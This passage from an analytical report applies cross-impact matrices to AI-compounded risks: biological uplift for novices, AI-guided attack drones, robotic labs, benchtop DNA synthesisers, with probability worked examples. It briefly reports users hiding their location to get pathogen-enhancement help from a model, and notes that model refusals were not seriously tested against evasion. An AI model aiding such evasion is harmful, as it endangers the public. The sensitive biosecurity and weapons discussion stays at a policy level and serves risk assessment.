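AI could help to create new viruses through design tools, as well as teach people to make known ones. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats recent work on AI-produced viruses as a reason to build several layers of defence now. In one prominent result, Samuel King and colleagues used an AI model to generate viruses that infect bacteria. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes that the result was novel, comparing it to training a model on many copies of a famous poem and then crediting it with writing poetry.

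This dispute does not affect A, which is about help for novices. Design tools need their own row. Righetti also models them separately, and adding virus discovery to the other two capabilities raises the model's expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

There is also some new evidence about willingness, the assumption that Righetti's result depends on heavily. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that people make such requests, but they aren't enough to estimate how common willingness is, because a hidden location doesn't prove an intention to cause harm and nobody knows how many cases the company missed.

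The most recent conditional forecasts come from AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models gave a median chance of 0.47 per cent that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. Their forecasts rose by a factor of 1.42 on the condition that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. The factor of 1.42 does not belong in the cell from A to B because the condition is general AI progress, and the outcome is far larger than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths and need not involve biology.

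### How AI lowers biological risk

A matrix filled only from studies of misuse would leave out the ways AI protects people, which would appear as odds multipliers below 1. The clearest candidate is faster detection. In the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), Amanda Wolthuizen of Imperial College London writes that AI is already cutting the time for genetic sequencing and pathogen surveillance from weeks to hours.

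Faster detection can keep an outbreak below the 100,000 deaths that B requires, even though it doesn't stop the outbreak from starting. If cases double every five days, for example, a response that begins 14 days sooner faces about a seventh as many cases. The gain would be much smaller if most of the delay came before the analysis, with patients slow to see a doctor or clinics taking few samples. The multiplier therefore depends on the whole public health system and can't be estimated only from the weeks that AI saves in one step.

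Other protective uses are still proposals. The Belfer Center list includes AI systems that would screen DNA orders centrally and gather early signs of epidemics. The matrix should include them as possible events, each with its own initial probability, because counting them as existing defences would understate the risk.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software improves quickly while defence depends on physical infrastructure, which improves more slowly. This is a plausible reason to expect the overall balance to worsen. Surveillance could still have a protective effect, so the matrix can keep both entries.

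Protective cells can also reintroduce the double counting described earlier. An expert who thought that the same AI would speed up vaccines may already have allowed for that in the conditional forecast. Righetti's figure of 1.0 per cent excludes new safeguards, so adding a protective cell to it is less likely to count the same effect twice. With the surveys, the analyst should add protective rows only for measures that the experts would not have assumed, such as a large new surveillance programme.

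### The cells that the evidence supports

For the cell from A to B, 2.3 is the best available entry because the question behind it closely matches the wording of A. The analyst should also run the matrix with 1, in case a successful trial would be no evidence about real attackers, and with about 4, which is close to the adjusted figure from Righetti's model. The research on AI and biology fills only this one of the small matrix's twelve cells. The three cells from B are "no effect" because of the staggered dates, and the other eight involve robotic laboratories or DNA synthesisers.

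The table lists the published estimates and their dates. Some of the ranges are intervals from the studies, and others show how much the estimate changes under a different assumption.

| Supposition | Outcome and change | Odds ratio | Date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top virology team on a test | Human-caused epidemic in 2028: 0.3% to 1.5% | 5.1 | Published July 2025; condition met by April 2025 | 1 to 5.1, where 1 reflects the later panel's unchanged 0.3% |
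| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | Human-caused epidemic in 2028: 0.3% to 1.25% | 4.2 | Published July 2025 | 1.3 with both safeguards, 4.2 without |
| A: a repeat trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | Large human-caused outbreak in 2028: 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | Surveys from August 2025 | 1 if uplift stays absent, 4.4 if half succeed |
| AI coaches novices in the laboratory and helps to plan attacks | Epidemic from a lone attacker, per year: 0.15% to 1.0% | 6.7, or about 3.9 for B as a whole | 2025 | 0.02–1.4% before, 0.15–13% after |
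| A novice has mid-2025 AI models | Completion of the core laboratory tasks: 6.6% to 5.2% | 0.8 | June to August 2025 | Ratio of success rates from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| AI speeds up the detection of outbreaks | Human-caused epidemic: lower | Below 1 | September 2026 | Direction only |

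## Filling the matrix for AI, robotics and manufacturing

Eight cells of the small matrix are still empty, and several can be filled from the wording of the events alone. A is the result of a trial whose organisers supply the laboratory and materials, so robotic laboratories without human review (R) and unscreened DNA synthesisers (M) can hardly affect it, and the cells from R and M to A can be "no effect". The cells from A to R and M are close to that too, since a trial result doesn't open a laboratory or put a machine on sale, though it might alarm a regulator into acting. R and M probably have little influence on each other. The two remaining cells, for the effects of R and M on the chance of an epidemic (B), matter most.

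A fuller matrix would also need rows for drones, general-purpose robots, 3D-printed weapons and automated factories. There is less evidence on each of these than on biology, and much of it doesn't measure the effect that the cell is meant to record.

### Arriving sooner and being more dangerous

AI can make another technology arrive sooner, or make it more harmful once it arrives. A single matrix cell for AI's effect on the harm mixes the two.

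Suppose a new machine has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the market by the deadline. The chance of a particular harm is 5 per cent if it does and 1 per cent if it does not, or 1.8 per cent overall. If AI raises the machine's chance of arriving to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the overall chance of harm becomes 3.4 per cent. It would also become 3.4 per cent if AI instead raised the chance of harm with the machine from 5 to 13 per cent. The cell would contain an odds ratio of 1.9 in both cases.

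A government would need to know which case it faced. Licensing that held the machine's chance of arrival at 20 per cent would cancel AI's effect in the first case and change nothing in the second. A lock that prevented AI-assisted misuse of the machine would do the reverse.

The arrival effect belongs in the cell from AI to the machine, and the calculation then carries it on to the harm. If an expert also includes it in the cell from AI to the harm, the calculation counts it twice. The danger effect is harder to place because AI changes the strength of the link between the machine and the harm. That involves three events, and an ordinary cell covers only two.

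### Drones and general-purpose robots

Most attack drones depend on a pilot's radio link, which an enemy can jam. AI has a large danger effect here because it lets the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the share of drones that successfully engage their targets at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it.

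CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, which fits only the most cautious reading of its ranges. An increase from 20 to 70 per cent is a factor of 3.5, while one from 10 to 80 per cent is a factor of 8. The corresponding odds ratios are about 9 and 36. For a rare epidemic, it hardly mattered whether the analyst multiplied odds or probabilities, but here confusing the two would make the matrix entry several times too large or too small.

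These figures come from the battlefield, where drones weren't assigned to missions at random, so the better-performing drones may have had easier targets or better crews. The figures also reflect heavy jamming. Without jamming, piloted drones already do fairly well, so AI adds less. If piloted drones succeeded 60 per cent of the time and AI raised that to 75 per cent (both figures invented), the odds ratio would be only 2. An analyst assessing an attack on a stadium without jamming therefore shouldn't reuse the number from Ukraine.

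Access to the software is a weak barrier. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine started from publicly available AI models and retrained them on its own combat footage. The footage is harder to get, and CSIS notes that target recognition needs constant new data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

The matrix does not need a row for "Armies use AI-guided drones" because armies already use them. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

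How far AI has replaced the operator is less clear. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. This is consistent with Kryzhanivska's account if the designs exist but are not reliable enough to use without supervision. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. A useful row would therefore be an event that is still uncertain, such as an army admitting that most of its strikes in a given month had no human approval of the target.

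There are no figures for general-purpose robots comparable to those for drones. Older robots repeat programmed movements, but AI may let one machine follow spoken instructions and handle unfamiliar objects, which should bring general-purpose robots into use sooner. AI could make these robots safer by helping them recognise people and avoid hitting them, or more dangerous by letting them accept any instruction, including harmful ones. The danger cell should stay blank because even the direction of the effect is unknown.

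### Robotic laboratories

A robotic laboratory is often called a self-driving laboratory when software also picks the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how such a laboratory works in a loop. The software starts from what is known, selects the next experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment, and the software analyses the results, updates its model and begins again. A cloud laboratory is one that customers operate remotely.

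The largest published demonstration connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the model look for cheaper recipes for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months (OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000). The best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous best.

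That 40 per cent saving is good evidence that AI can run a long series of experiments through robots, but poor evidence of how much the AI itself contributed. The study had no comparison group in which people, or an older optimisation program, used the same robots. Between rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract, and from the fourth round the model could read the paper that described the previous record. People also prepared the reagents and loaded the machines throughout.

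*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with nine experts experienced in both biology and programming. The task was to write code that makes a small laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The experts, who had up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored perfectly on all ten attempts. When an older model's code ran on a real robot, all three DNA assemblies worked, although a person set out the materials, described them to the model and passed back error messages.

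This benchmark, like others in which the AI works alone, does not measure uplift. The result also does not bear on A, which concerns novices working with their own hands. The result would need a separate row, "AI can turn a written request into a working robot program", and that event has already happened for simple procedures.

The arrival effect on R is probably upward, but its size is unknown. Easier programming should bring more customers to cloud laboratories, and a provider with many small orders has a reason to stop reading each one. However, a provider could also have AI check every order, which might catch more problems than a tired employee would.

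On danger, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues generally that automation which lowers the barrier for legitimate researchers also lowers it for misuse. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls on chemical and biological weapons. These controls mostly cover things that cross borders, but a cloud laboratory's customer can use its equipment from abroad without moving it. Accidents are also a risk, because a wrong command to a laboratory, unlike a wrong sentence from a chatbot, can directly break equipment or create a hazard.

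The best argument for a small number in the cell from R to B comes from a biologist's forum post, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, which counts only a handful of commercial providers. RAND, an American research organisation, counted 15 in 2025, but the post argues that most of those are internal facilities closed to outsiders. One provider's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each laboratory has its own programming language, and new customers have to talk to staff, who ask what the work is for. The post describes contract research companies, where people do the work by hand, as a greater concern.

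These obstacles all exist in laboratories today, but under R one of them is gone. If a laboratory completes orders that no employee has read, the awkward conversation with staff no longer protects anyone. The high price and the poor fit between mass automation and one-off work would remain. So the entry should be above 1, but the post's reassurance about today's risk isn't a reason to keep it close to 1.

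### Benchtop DNA synthesis

The only published forecasts for desktop DNA synthesisers are about when more capable machines will arrive. When the Institute for Progress published *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), the machines could make pieces of up to about 120 bases (the letters of DNA), too short to help much in building a whole virus. One model cost $292,000. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate when a machine would be able to make pieces of 5,000 bases. The median forecast was September 2028, and the middle half of the forecast ran from August 2027 to May 2030.

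These dates show that an arrival effect depends strongly on the deadline, so an odds ratio for arrival is meaningless without its date. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brought every date forward by a year. The chance of a 5,000-base machine by August 2027 would rise from 25 per cent to just under 50, an odds ratio of nearly 3. In a matrix with a deadline of 2045, the chance would barely change, because the machine would almost certainly be on sale by then anyway.

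The forecasters did not say how their dates depended on AI. According to the institute, AI gives manufacturers more reason to improve their machines, because AI tools now propose far more proteins than anyone can make, which raises demand for synthetic DNA. But the institute also says that the companies that make DNA centrally sell it at close to cost and can adopt the same technical advances, so benchtop machines may stay a niche product. The median forecast was that only 54 of the 5,000-base machines would be sold worldwide.

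This also shows that M should have a minimum length. As worded, M would include a machine that makes 120 bases without screening, although such a machine would add very little to the chance of an epidemic. Using the 1,500-base minimum already in international export-control lists would avoid an argument about where to draw the line.

AI could also make a given machine more dangerous. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes a RAND test in which eight models worked with a simulated synthesiser. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably passed, while older models made an error that would have ruined the result. One older model's design for a harmless fluorescent protein worked in a real laboratory after minor changes to its protocol. Four models refused every request that involved influenza, but the researchers warned against relying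 on refusals because they had not seriously tried to get round them.

The other route is screening, much of which works by comparing an order with known dangerous sequences. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a warning from the scientists David Baker and George Church that AI-designed proteins may resemble nothing in nature, which would make such comparisons less reliable. If so, AI reduces the benefit of screening, and the risk rises both with and without M while the gap between the two shrinks. The odds ratio from M to B would then fall, which an analyst looking only at that ratio might mistake for lower risk.

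*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis in which screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. This supports the direction of the M-to-B cell. But converting the benefit-cost ratio into an odds ratio requires knowing the probability and damage used in the analysis, which also covers gene synthesis in general, most of which happens in central facilities.

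### Printed weapons and automated factories

AI might help someone adapt a printable gun design or work out why a print failed. But people have shared working designs online since 2013, so AI may add little danger, and this looks like the case of substitutes described earlier. AI built into printers could also detect gun parts and block their printing. No trial seems to have compared people with and without AI on such a task, and there seems to be no forecast of deaths from printed weapons that depends on AI.

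Automated factories are harder still, because factories make everything from cars to explosives. AI that schedules production and controls robots could let a country make far more drones with the same workforce. It could also leave fewer employees able to notice and report illegal production. But fewer people would work near dangerous machinery. These effects belong in different columns because they concern different harms, and an expert asked for one number would have to decide privately which harm to consider.

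### What patents can supply

Where experts have no numbers, an analyst can calculate a matrix from data. Patents are a common choice because a patent that covers two technologies shows that somebody combined them. *Identifying Core Robot Technologies by Analyzing Patent Co-classification Information* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2019) fills a matrix of robot technologies this way, using each patent's official classes.

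An earlier matrix, from a team in South Korea in 2016, covers humanoid robots. The team used software to sort the words in 901 American patents from before the end of 2015 into 13 topics, which it treated as sub-technologies. It then matched patents to topics by keyword. A patent could belong to several topics, and 447 did. The team measured the impact of one technology on another as the share of the first technology's patents that also belonged to the second.

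Suppose 40 patents concern walking, 100 concern vision, and 20 concern both. The impact of walking on vision is 20/40, or 0.5. The impact of vision on walking is 20/100, or 0.2. These figures are conditional probabilities only for a patent drawn at random from the collection. They differ only because the two groups differ in size, so the difference doesn't show which technology drives the other.

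This first calculation left out the 329 patents that matched only one topic, which raised every impact. The team recognised the loss of information and averaged the results with a second matrix based on keyword frequencies. They kept only links above 0.2, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Robotic vehicles had links to the most other technologies. Remote-control stations for robots and systems for robots that visit hospital patients had the strongest effects on each other. Two technologies had no links.

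The prominence of robotic vehicles may be partly an artefact. If 30 per cent of the patents involved vehicles, a technology unrelated to vehicles would still show an impact of about 0.3 on them, which is above the cutoff. The usual correction, known as lift, divides the impact by that 30 per cent, so that 1 means no association. The team explained lift but did not use it for the matrix.

Even a corrected figure would show only that inventors combine two technologies, perhaps because both depend on cheaper sensors, and not that the risk has changed. A patent may describe something that never works or never sells, and patents don't record accidents. They are at best weak evidence about a technology's arrival and no evidence about its danger. Patent data also goes out of date quickly. LexisNexis, a data company, found that patenting by inventors in China on the control and planning of humanoid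 robots has grown about fivefold in the past decade, with nearly all of that growth coming after the 2016 matrix.

Analysts could still use patents at an earlier stage to decide which pairs of technologies in a large matrix are worth an expert's time.

### The survey that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have asked experts for conditional risk probabilities on AI with robotics or AI with manufacturing, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AI and epidemics. The institute's survey came closest, but it asked about DNA screening only in combination with safeguards on AI models. The benchtop forecasts are not conditional on AI. Koessler and Schuett mention a 2023 cross-impact study by Kilian and colleagues, but it covered broad factors in AI development rather than these pairs. The Federation of American Scientists' workshops on AI and global risk drew more than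 300 people and covered biology, cyber security, nuclear weapons and the military, but none was about civilian robots or factories.

Asking the missing questions would take little work. For M, a panel that had already estimated the overall chance of B would estimate it twice more, first assuming that an unscreened machine above the minimum length is on sale at the end of 2027, and then assuming that none is. The panel would also estimate the chance of such a machine being on sale, with and without a stated advance in AI design tools, to give the arrival effect separately. The estimates might be poor, but an analyst could at least see how widely they varied.

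In the table, a cell is "measured" if somebody has counted outcomes with and without the technology, "elicited" if experts have given the conditional probabilities, "inferred" if related evidence supports a direction but no number, and "unknown" if even the direction is in doubt. The cell from A to B is there for comparison.

| Cell | Arrival or danger | Direction | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
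| AI guidance → a drone hits its target | Danger | Up, odds ratio about 9 to 36 | Measured | Wartime figures, no random assignment |
| AI guidance → deaths from drone attacks outside war | Danger | Up | Inferred | Less jamming, so probably a smaller effect than in Ukraine |
| AI → general-purpose robots in wide use | Arrival | Up | Inferred | No forecast that depends on AI |
| AI → harm from general-purpose robots | Danger | Unclear | Unknown | Better perception and easier misuse pull in opposite directions |
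| AI → robotic laboratories without human review (R) | Arrival | Probably up | Inferred | AI could also do the reviewing |
| R → human-caused epidemic (B) | Danger | Up | Inferred | Evidence describes laboratories that still have human review |
| AI → benchtop synthesisers that make long sequences | Arrival | Up | Inferred | Forecast dates do not separate out AI |
| Unscreened benchtop synthesisers (M) → B | Danger | Up | Inferred | Experts have judged screening only together with other safeguards |
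| AI → harm from printed weapons | Danger | Unclear, perhaps small | Unknown | No trial or forecast |
| AI → harm from automated factories | Both | Unclear | Unknown | Several different harms under one name |
| A → B, for comparison | Danger | Up, odds ratio 2.3 | Elicited | Forecasters disagree widely about the baseline |

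## Running the matrix and checking that its probabilities agree

Once the matrix is filled in, a computer program simulates the original card game thousands of times and counts the results. The version Gordon describes is easy to follow, but it can produce tidy results from probability estimates that contradict each other, so the analyst has to check the estimates before trusting a run.

### One play of the matrix

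Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program expressed each cross-impact as a coefficient from −10 to +10. The later version uses odds instead. Gordon's sample matrix has four unnamed events. In the layout below, each row gives an event's initial probability and its probability if one of the others occurs.

| Event affected | Initial probability | If 1 occurs | If 2 occurs | If 3 occurs | If 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
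| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

The program first converts each entry into an odds ratio. If event 2 occurs, for example, event 1 goes from 0.25 to 0.60. Its odds rise from 1/3 to 1.5, a ratio of 4.5. The program also needs a ratio for the case where event 2 does not occur. It calculates this from the rule that an event's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities with and without the other event:

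P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B|not A)

Each play then has four steps:

1. The program picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its current probability.
3. The program multiplies the odds of each undecided event by the ratio for occurrence or non-occurrence.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

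The next table follows one play of the sample matrix, with invented random numbers.

| Event drawn | Its current probability | Random number | Result | New probabilities of undecided events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Occurs | Event 1: 0.60, event 3: 0.60, event 4: 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Does not occur | Event 1: 0.60, event 3: 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Occurs | Event 1: 0.44 |
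| 1 | 0.44 | 0.52 | Does not occur | None left |

In the second row, event 4 fails to occur. By the weighted-average rule, event 3 has a probability of 0.95 without event 4, so its odds go from 3 to 19, a ratio of 6.3. Event 2 has already lowered the odds of event 3 to 1.5, and multiplying by 6.3 gives 9.5, or a probability of 0.90. (The printed formula multiplies the "initial odds", but impacts can only accumulate if the program multiplies the current odds, as here.)

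The play ends with a scenario in which events 2 and 3 happen and events 1 and 4 do not. After many plays, each event's new probability is the share of plays in which it occurred. Repeating random draws in this way is called the Monte Carlo method.

The first full run uses the experts' figures unchanged. Gordon calls it the calibration run, although it compares the figures with each other rather than with actual outcomes. If the experts' initial probabilities already allowed for the other events, the run should return roughly the same probabilities. Gordon attributes any differences to inconsistent judgements or to interactions among three or more events.

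Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many plays. An epidemic with a 0.3 per cent chance would occur about 30 times in 10,000 plays, but luck alone could easily make the count 20 or 40. Roponen and Salo give this as a reason why the early simulations are poorly suited to rare but serious scenarios. Extra plays take little time on a modern computer, and a small matrix does not need random draws at all. Four events have 24 possible orders and 16 possible outcomes, so a program can calculate the probabilities exactly by working through all 384 combinations. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) proposed another way to avoid simulation, by calculating bounds on the chance that several events all occur or all fail to occur.

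### Changing an entry and running it again

In a sensitivity run, the analyst changes one doubtful judgement and runs the matrix again. If the results barely move, the judgement needs no more work. In a policy run, the analyst changes an initial probability or adds an event to represent something a government or company might do, and compares the result with the first run.

The small matrix on AI and biology can show both. Suppose the human-caused epidemic (B) has a 0.25 per cent chance if none of the other events occurs. Novices have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the laboratory threshold with AI (A), which would multiply the odds of B by 2.3. Robotic laboratories have a 20 per cent chance of accepting unreviewed orders (R), which would multiply the odds of B by 1.2. Manufacturers have a 50 per cent chance of selling unscreened DNA synthesisers (M), which would multiply the odds of B by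 1.5. The odds ratio of 2.3 comes from published forecasts, and the other figures are invented. A, R and M do not affect each other, and their deadlines fall before the epidemic, so the program always determines B last.

The overall chance of B is then 0.367 per cent. Preventing A lowers it to 0.325 per cent, and preventing M lowers it to 0.294 per cent. Preventing M helps more because M is five times as likely to happen, but ranking the dangers by the odds ratios in their cells would put A first.

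In a sensitivity run on the same figures, changing A's odds ratio from 2.3 to 1 or 4 gives an overall chance of B of 0.325 or 0.421 per cent. Raising the chance of B without the other events from 0.25 to 1 per cent gives an overall chance of almost 1.5 per cent. Forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of four, so the starting figure for B deserves more research than the cell from A to B.

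Running the events in random order would distort these tests, as it did in Gordon's policy runs for the chemical industry. In his matrix, the chance of declining returns on conventional research falls from 0.20 to 0.05 if companies do much of their chemical research on computers. But when he makes the computer research certain and runs the matrix, the chance falls only to 0.13. In another test, government intervention should double the same chance to 0.40, but it rises only to 0.29.

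The other changes in these tests are also about half as large as the entries imply. Random order would produce this pattern, because in half of the plays the program decides the affected event before the event that the analyst has made certain, so the impact can't change the outcome. A policy run on A and B would have the same problem. If B starts at 0.3 per cent and A raises it to 0.7 per cent, a run with A certain would report about 0.5 per cent. The program should decide the event under test first, and should always decide causes before their effects where the dates are known.

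### The range for a conditional probability

If an expert's initial probabilities already allow for the other events, they limit what the expert can say about conditional probabilities. The limits follow from the weighted-average rule. The chance of B without A has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(B|A), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

max(0, (P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A)) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(1, P(B)/P(A))

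If event A has a probability of 0.60 and event B has a probability of 0.50, then P(B|A), the probability of B given A, must be between 0.17 and 0.83. An answer of 0.90 would mean that both events happen in 54 out of 100 futures, but B happens in only 50.

For rare events, the upper limit matters most. The July 2025 survey's medians for an epidemic were 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists. One person could consistently hold both estimates only if they put the chance of AI matching such a team at no more than 0.3/1.5, or 20 per cent. If that chance were 30 per cent, epidemics in futures with such AI would alone contribute 0.45 per cent (30 per cent of 1.5 per cent), which exceeds the overall risk of 0.3 per cent.

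The AI result can have a probability as high as 20 per cent only if epidemics never happen without it. An expert who thinks that laboratory accidents and other causes would leave a 0.2 per cent risk without the AI result must give that result less than an 8 per cent chance. Once the AI result has happened, its probability is 1 and the two limits meet at P(B), so the baseline and conditional probabilities must be equal. An expert who gave different figures for them has to revise at least one.

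These limits apply to one person's beliefs. Panel medians can break them even when every member is consistent, as in this invented example:

| Expert | Chance of the AI result | Chance of an epidemic | Chance of an epidemic given the AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Second | 10% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Third | 40% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Median | 40% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

All three experts' answers are within the limits, but the panel's medians are not, since 40 per cent of 1.5 per cent is 0.6 per cent. The contradiction arises because each median is taken separately. An analyst should therefore test each expert's answers rather than the panel's medians.

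To get coherent group figures, the analyst can calculate each expert's joint probability of the AI result and an epidemic, average these across experts, and divide by the average probability of the AI result. Here that gives a conditional probability of 1.15 per cent and an overall risk of 0.53 per cent. But averages give a lot of weight to the most worried expert, which is often why researchers report medians.

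### A matrix that passes the limits and still contradicts itself

Gordon's sample matrix is not coherent, even though all twelve of its entries are within the limits. The limits apply to each entry separately, but the two entries for each pair of events must also agree with each other.

Event 1 has a probability of 0.25, and event 2 has a probability of 0.50 if event 1 occurs. The chance of both is 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125. Starting from event 2 gives 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. Both calculations are supposed to give the chance that events 1 and 2 both happen, and one answer is almost twice the other. Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, requires them to be equal:

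P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B)

Every pair in the matrix breaks the rule.

| Pair | Joint probability starting from the first event | Joint probability starting from the second event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

In three of the pairs, even the directions of the two effects disagree. For example, event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, but event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. This is impossible for conditional probabilities, because if event A makes event B more likely, then B must also make A more likely.

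Running the matrix does not reveal the problem. For events 1 and 2 alone, the program decides event 1 first in half of the plays and uses the entry of 0.50, which makes the joint probability 0.125. In the other half it decides event 2 first, which makes it 0.24. Over many plays the program reports the average, about 0.18. Event 1 still occurs in 25 per cent of plays and event 2 in 40 per cent, as the experts said, because the program calculates the non-occurrence ratios to produce those totals.

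So the calibration run would look perfect. An analyst who checked only the single-event probabilities would conclude that the experts had been consistent, and would then use a joint probability that matches neither of their answers. That joint probability implies that event 2 has a 73 per cent chance if event 1 occurs, but the experts said 50. This is a serious fault when studying compounding risks, because the analyst mainly wants to know the chance that two things happen together.

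### If the entries are causes

A defender of the method could reply that the entries are meant to describe how one event causally affects another, not ordinary conditional probabilities, so Bayes' rule does not apply to them. "How likely is event 2 if event 1 happens first?" and "How likely is event 1 if event 2 happens first?" are about different futures, so their answers need not give the same joint probability.

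This is a good defence of some entries. In the chemical industry matrix, declining returns on conventional research raise the chance of a move to computers from 0.25 to 0.50, and the move to computers lowers the chance of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05. These figures are inconsistent as conditional probabilities, because they give two different joint probabilities, 0.10 and 0.0125, for the same pair of events. But they make sense as causal effects, since poor returns push companies to try something new, and the new method improves the returns.

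But this defence conflicts with the rest of the procedure, which treats the entries as ordinary conditional probabilities. Both the non-occurrence ratios and the limits come from the weighted-average rule, which need not hold for causal effects. Suppose a laboratory leak has a 50 per cent chance and a law closing such laboratories has a 60 per cent chance. If the law would prevent every later leak, the causal entry from the law to the leak is 0, well below the lower limit of 0.17. These numbers are consistent because in some futures the leak comes first and leads to the law. An analyst who applied the limits would therefore ask the expert to change a correct entry.

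Swain, Halverson and colleagues say the matrix cells in quantitative studies usually contain conditional probabilities, which suit the standard procedure. An analyst who wants the cells to represent causal effects instead has to build a model that treats them that way.

That model needs a realistic order of events. If the order is random, a law that takes three years to pass is as likely to come before something due next month as after it. The model also has to distinguish an event that hasn't happened yet from one that never will. When the program tests an event early in a play and the event fails, the program rules it out for good and immediately changes the odds of the others. In real life, nobody knows that an event has failed to happen by the end of 2027 until the year is over.

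Dividing the future into periods solves much of this. The experts give each event a probability in each period, and effects run only from earlier periods to later ones. The idea is almost as old as the method. *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (Amara, 1972) presented a calculus for events that depend on their sequence, and Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer experimented with time series at the Institute for the Future. The drawback is that the experts must answer more questions. Four events over three years need twelve initial probabilities instead of four, and the experts may also have to say how long each effect takes.

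The causal reading also changes what belongs in a cell when one event affects another through a third. In an invented example, A, B and C each have a 50 per cent chance. B has a 90 per cent chance if A occurs and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. C depends on B in the same way, and A affects C only through B. The conditional probability of C given A is therefore 82 per cent, although A has no direct effect on C.

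If an expert enters 0.82, the program counts the effect of A twice. When A and B both occur, it multiplies the odds of C by 4.6 for A and then by 9 for B, which gives a probability of 0.98. The right answer is 0.90, since A adds nothing once B has occurred. The expert's figures are coherent, but they are conditional probabilities and the procedure needs direct effects. Entering "no effect" from A to C would give 0.90, as long as the program determines B's outcome before C's.

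Experts seem to find it hard to separate direct from indirect effects. Hilborn (1974) reports in *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices* that people generally agree to leave indirect effects out, but include them anyway when they fill in a matrix. He thought this was the main reason the same person would rarely produce the same matrix twice. In one test, a researcher produced two very different matrices of a ten-variable system on the same day, despite having built several simulation models of it.

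Hilborn worked on ecological systems, and his matrices recorded how variables affect each other rather than the probabilities of events, but the same confusion over indirect effects arises in both. He proposed writing down the structure of a simulation first, even if its numbers are unknown, and copying the links from it into the matrix. He argued that if people know too little to do that, the value of the exercise is in the discussion, not the matrix. He doubted that even the most sophisticated algorithms for predicting from such matrices were useful.

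The small matrix on AI and biology avoids the problem of order because its dates are staggered. But its best-supported entry, the 2.3 for A, is not purely causal, since a successful trial might also make forecasters expect faster progress in AI generally. The figure is fine for updating a forecast after the trial, but it may be too high for estimating what preventing A would achieve.

### Repairing answers that conflict

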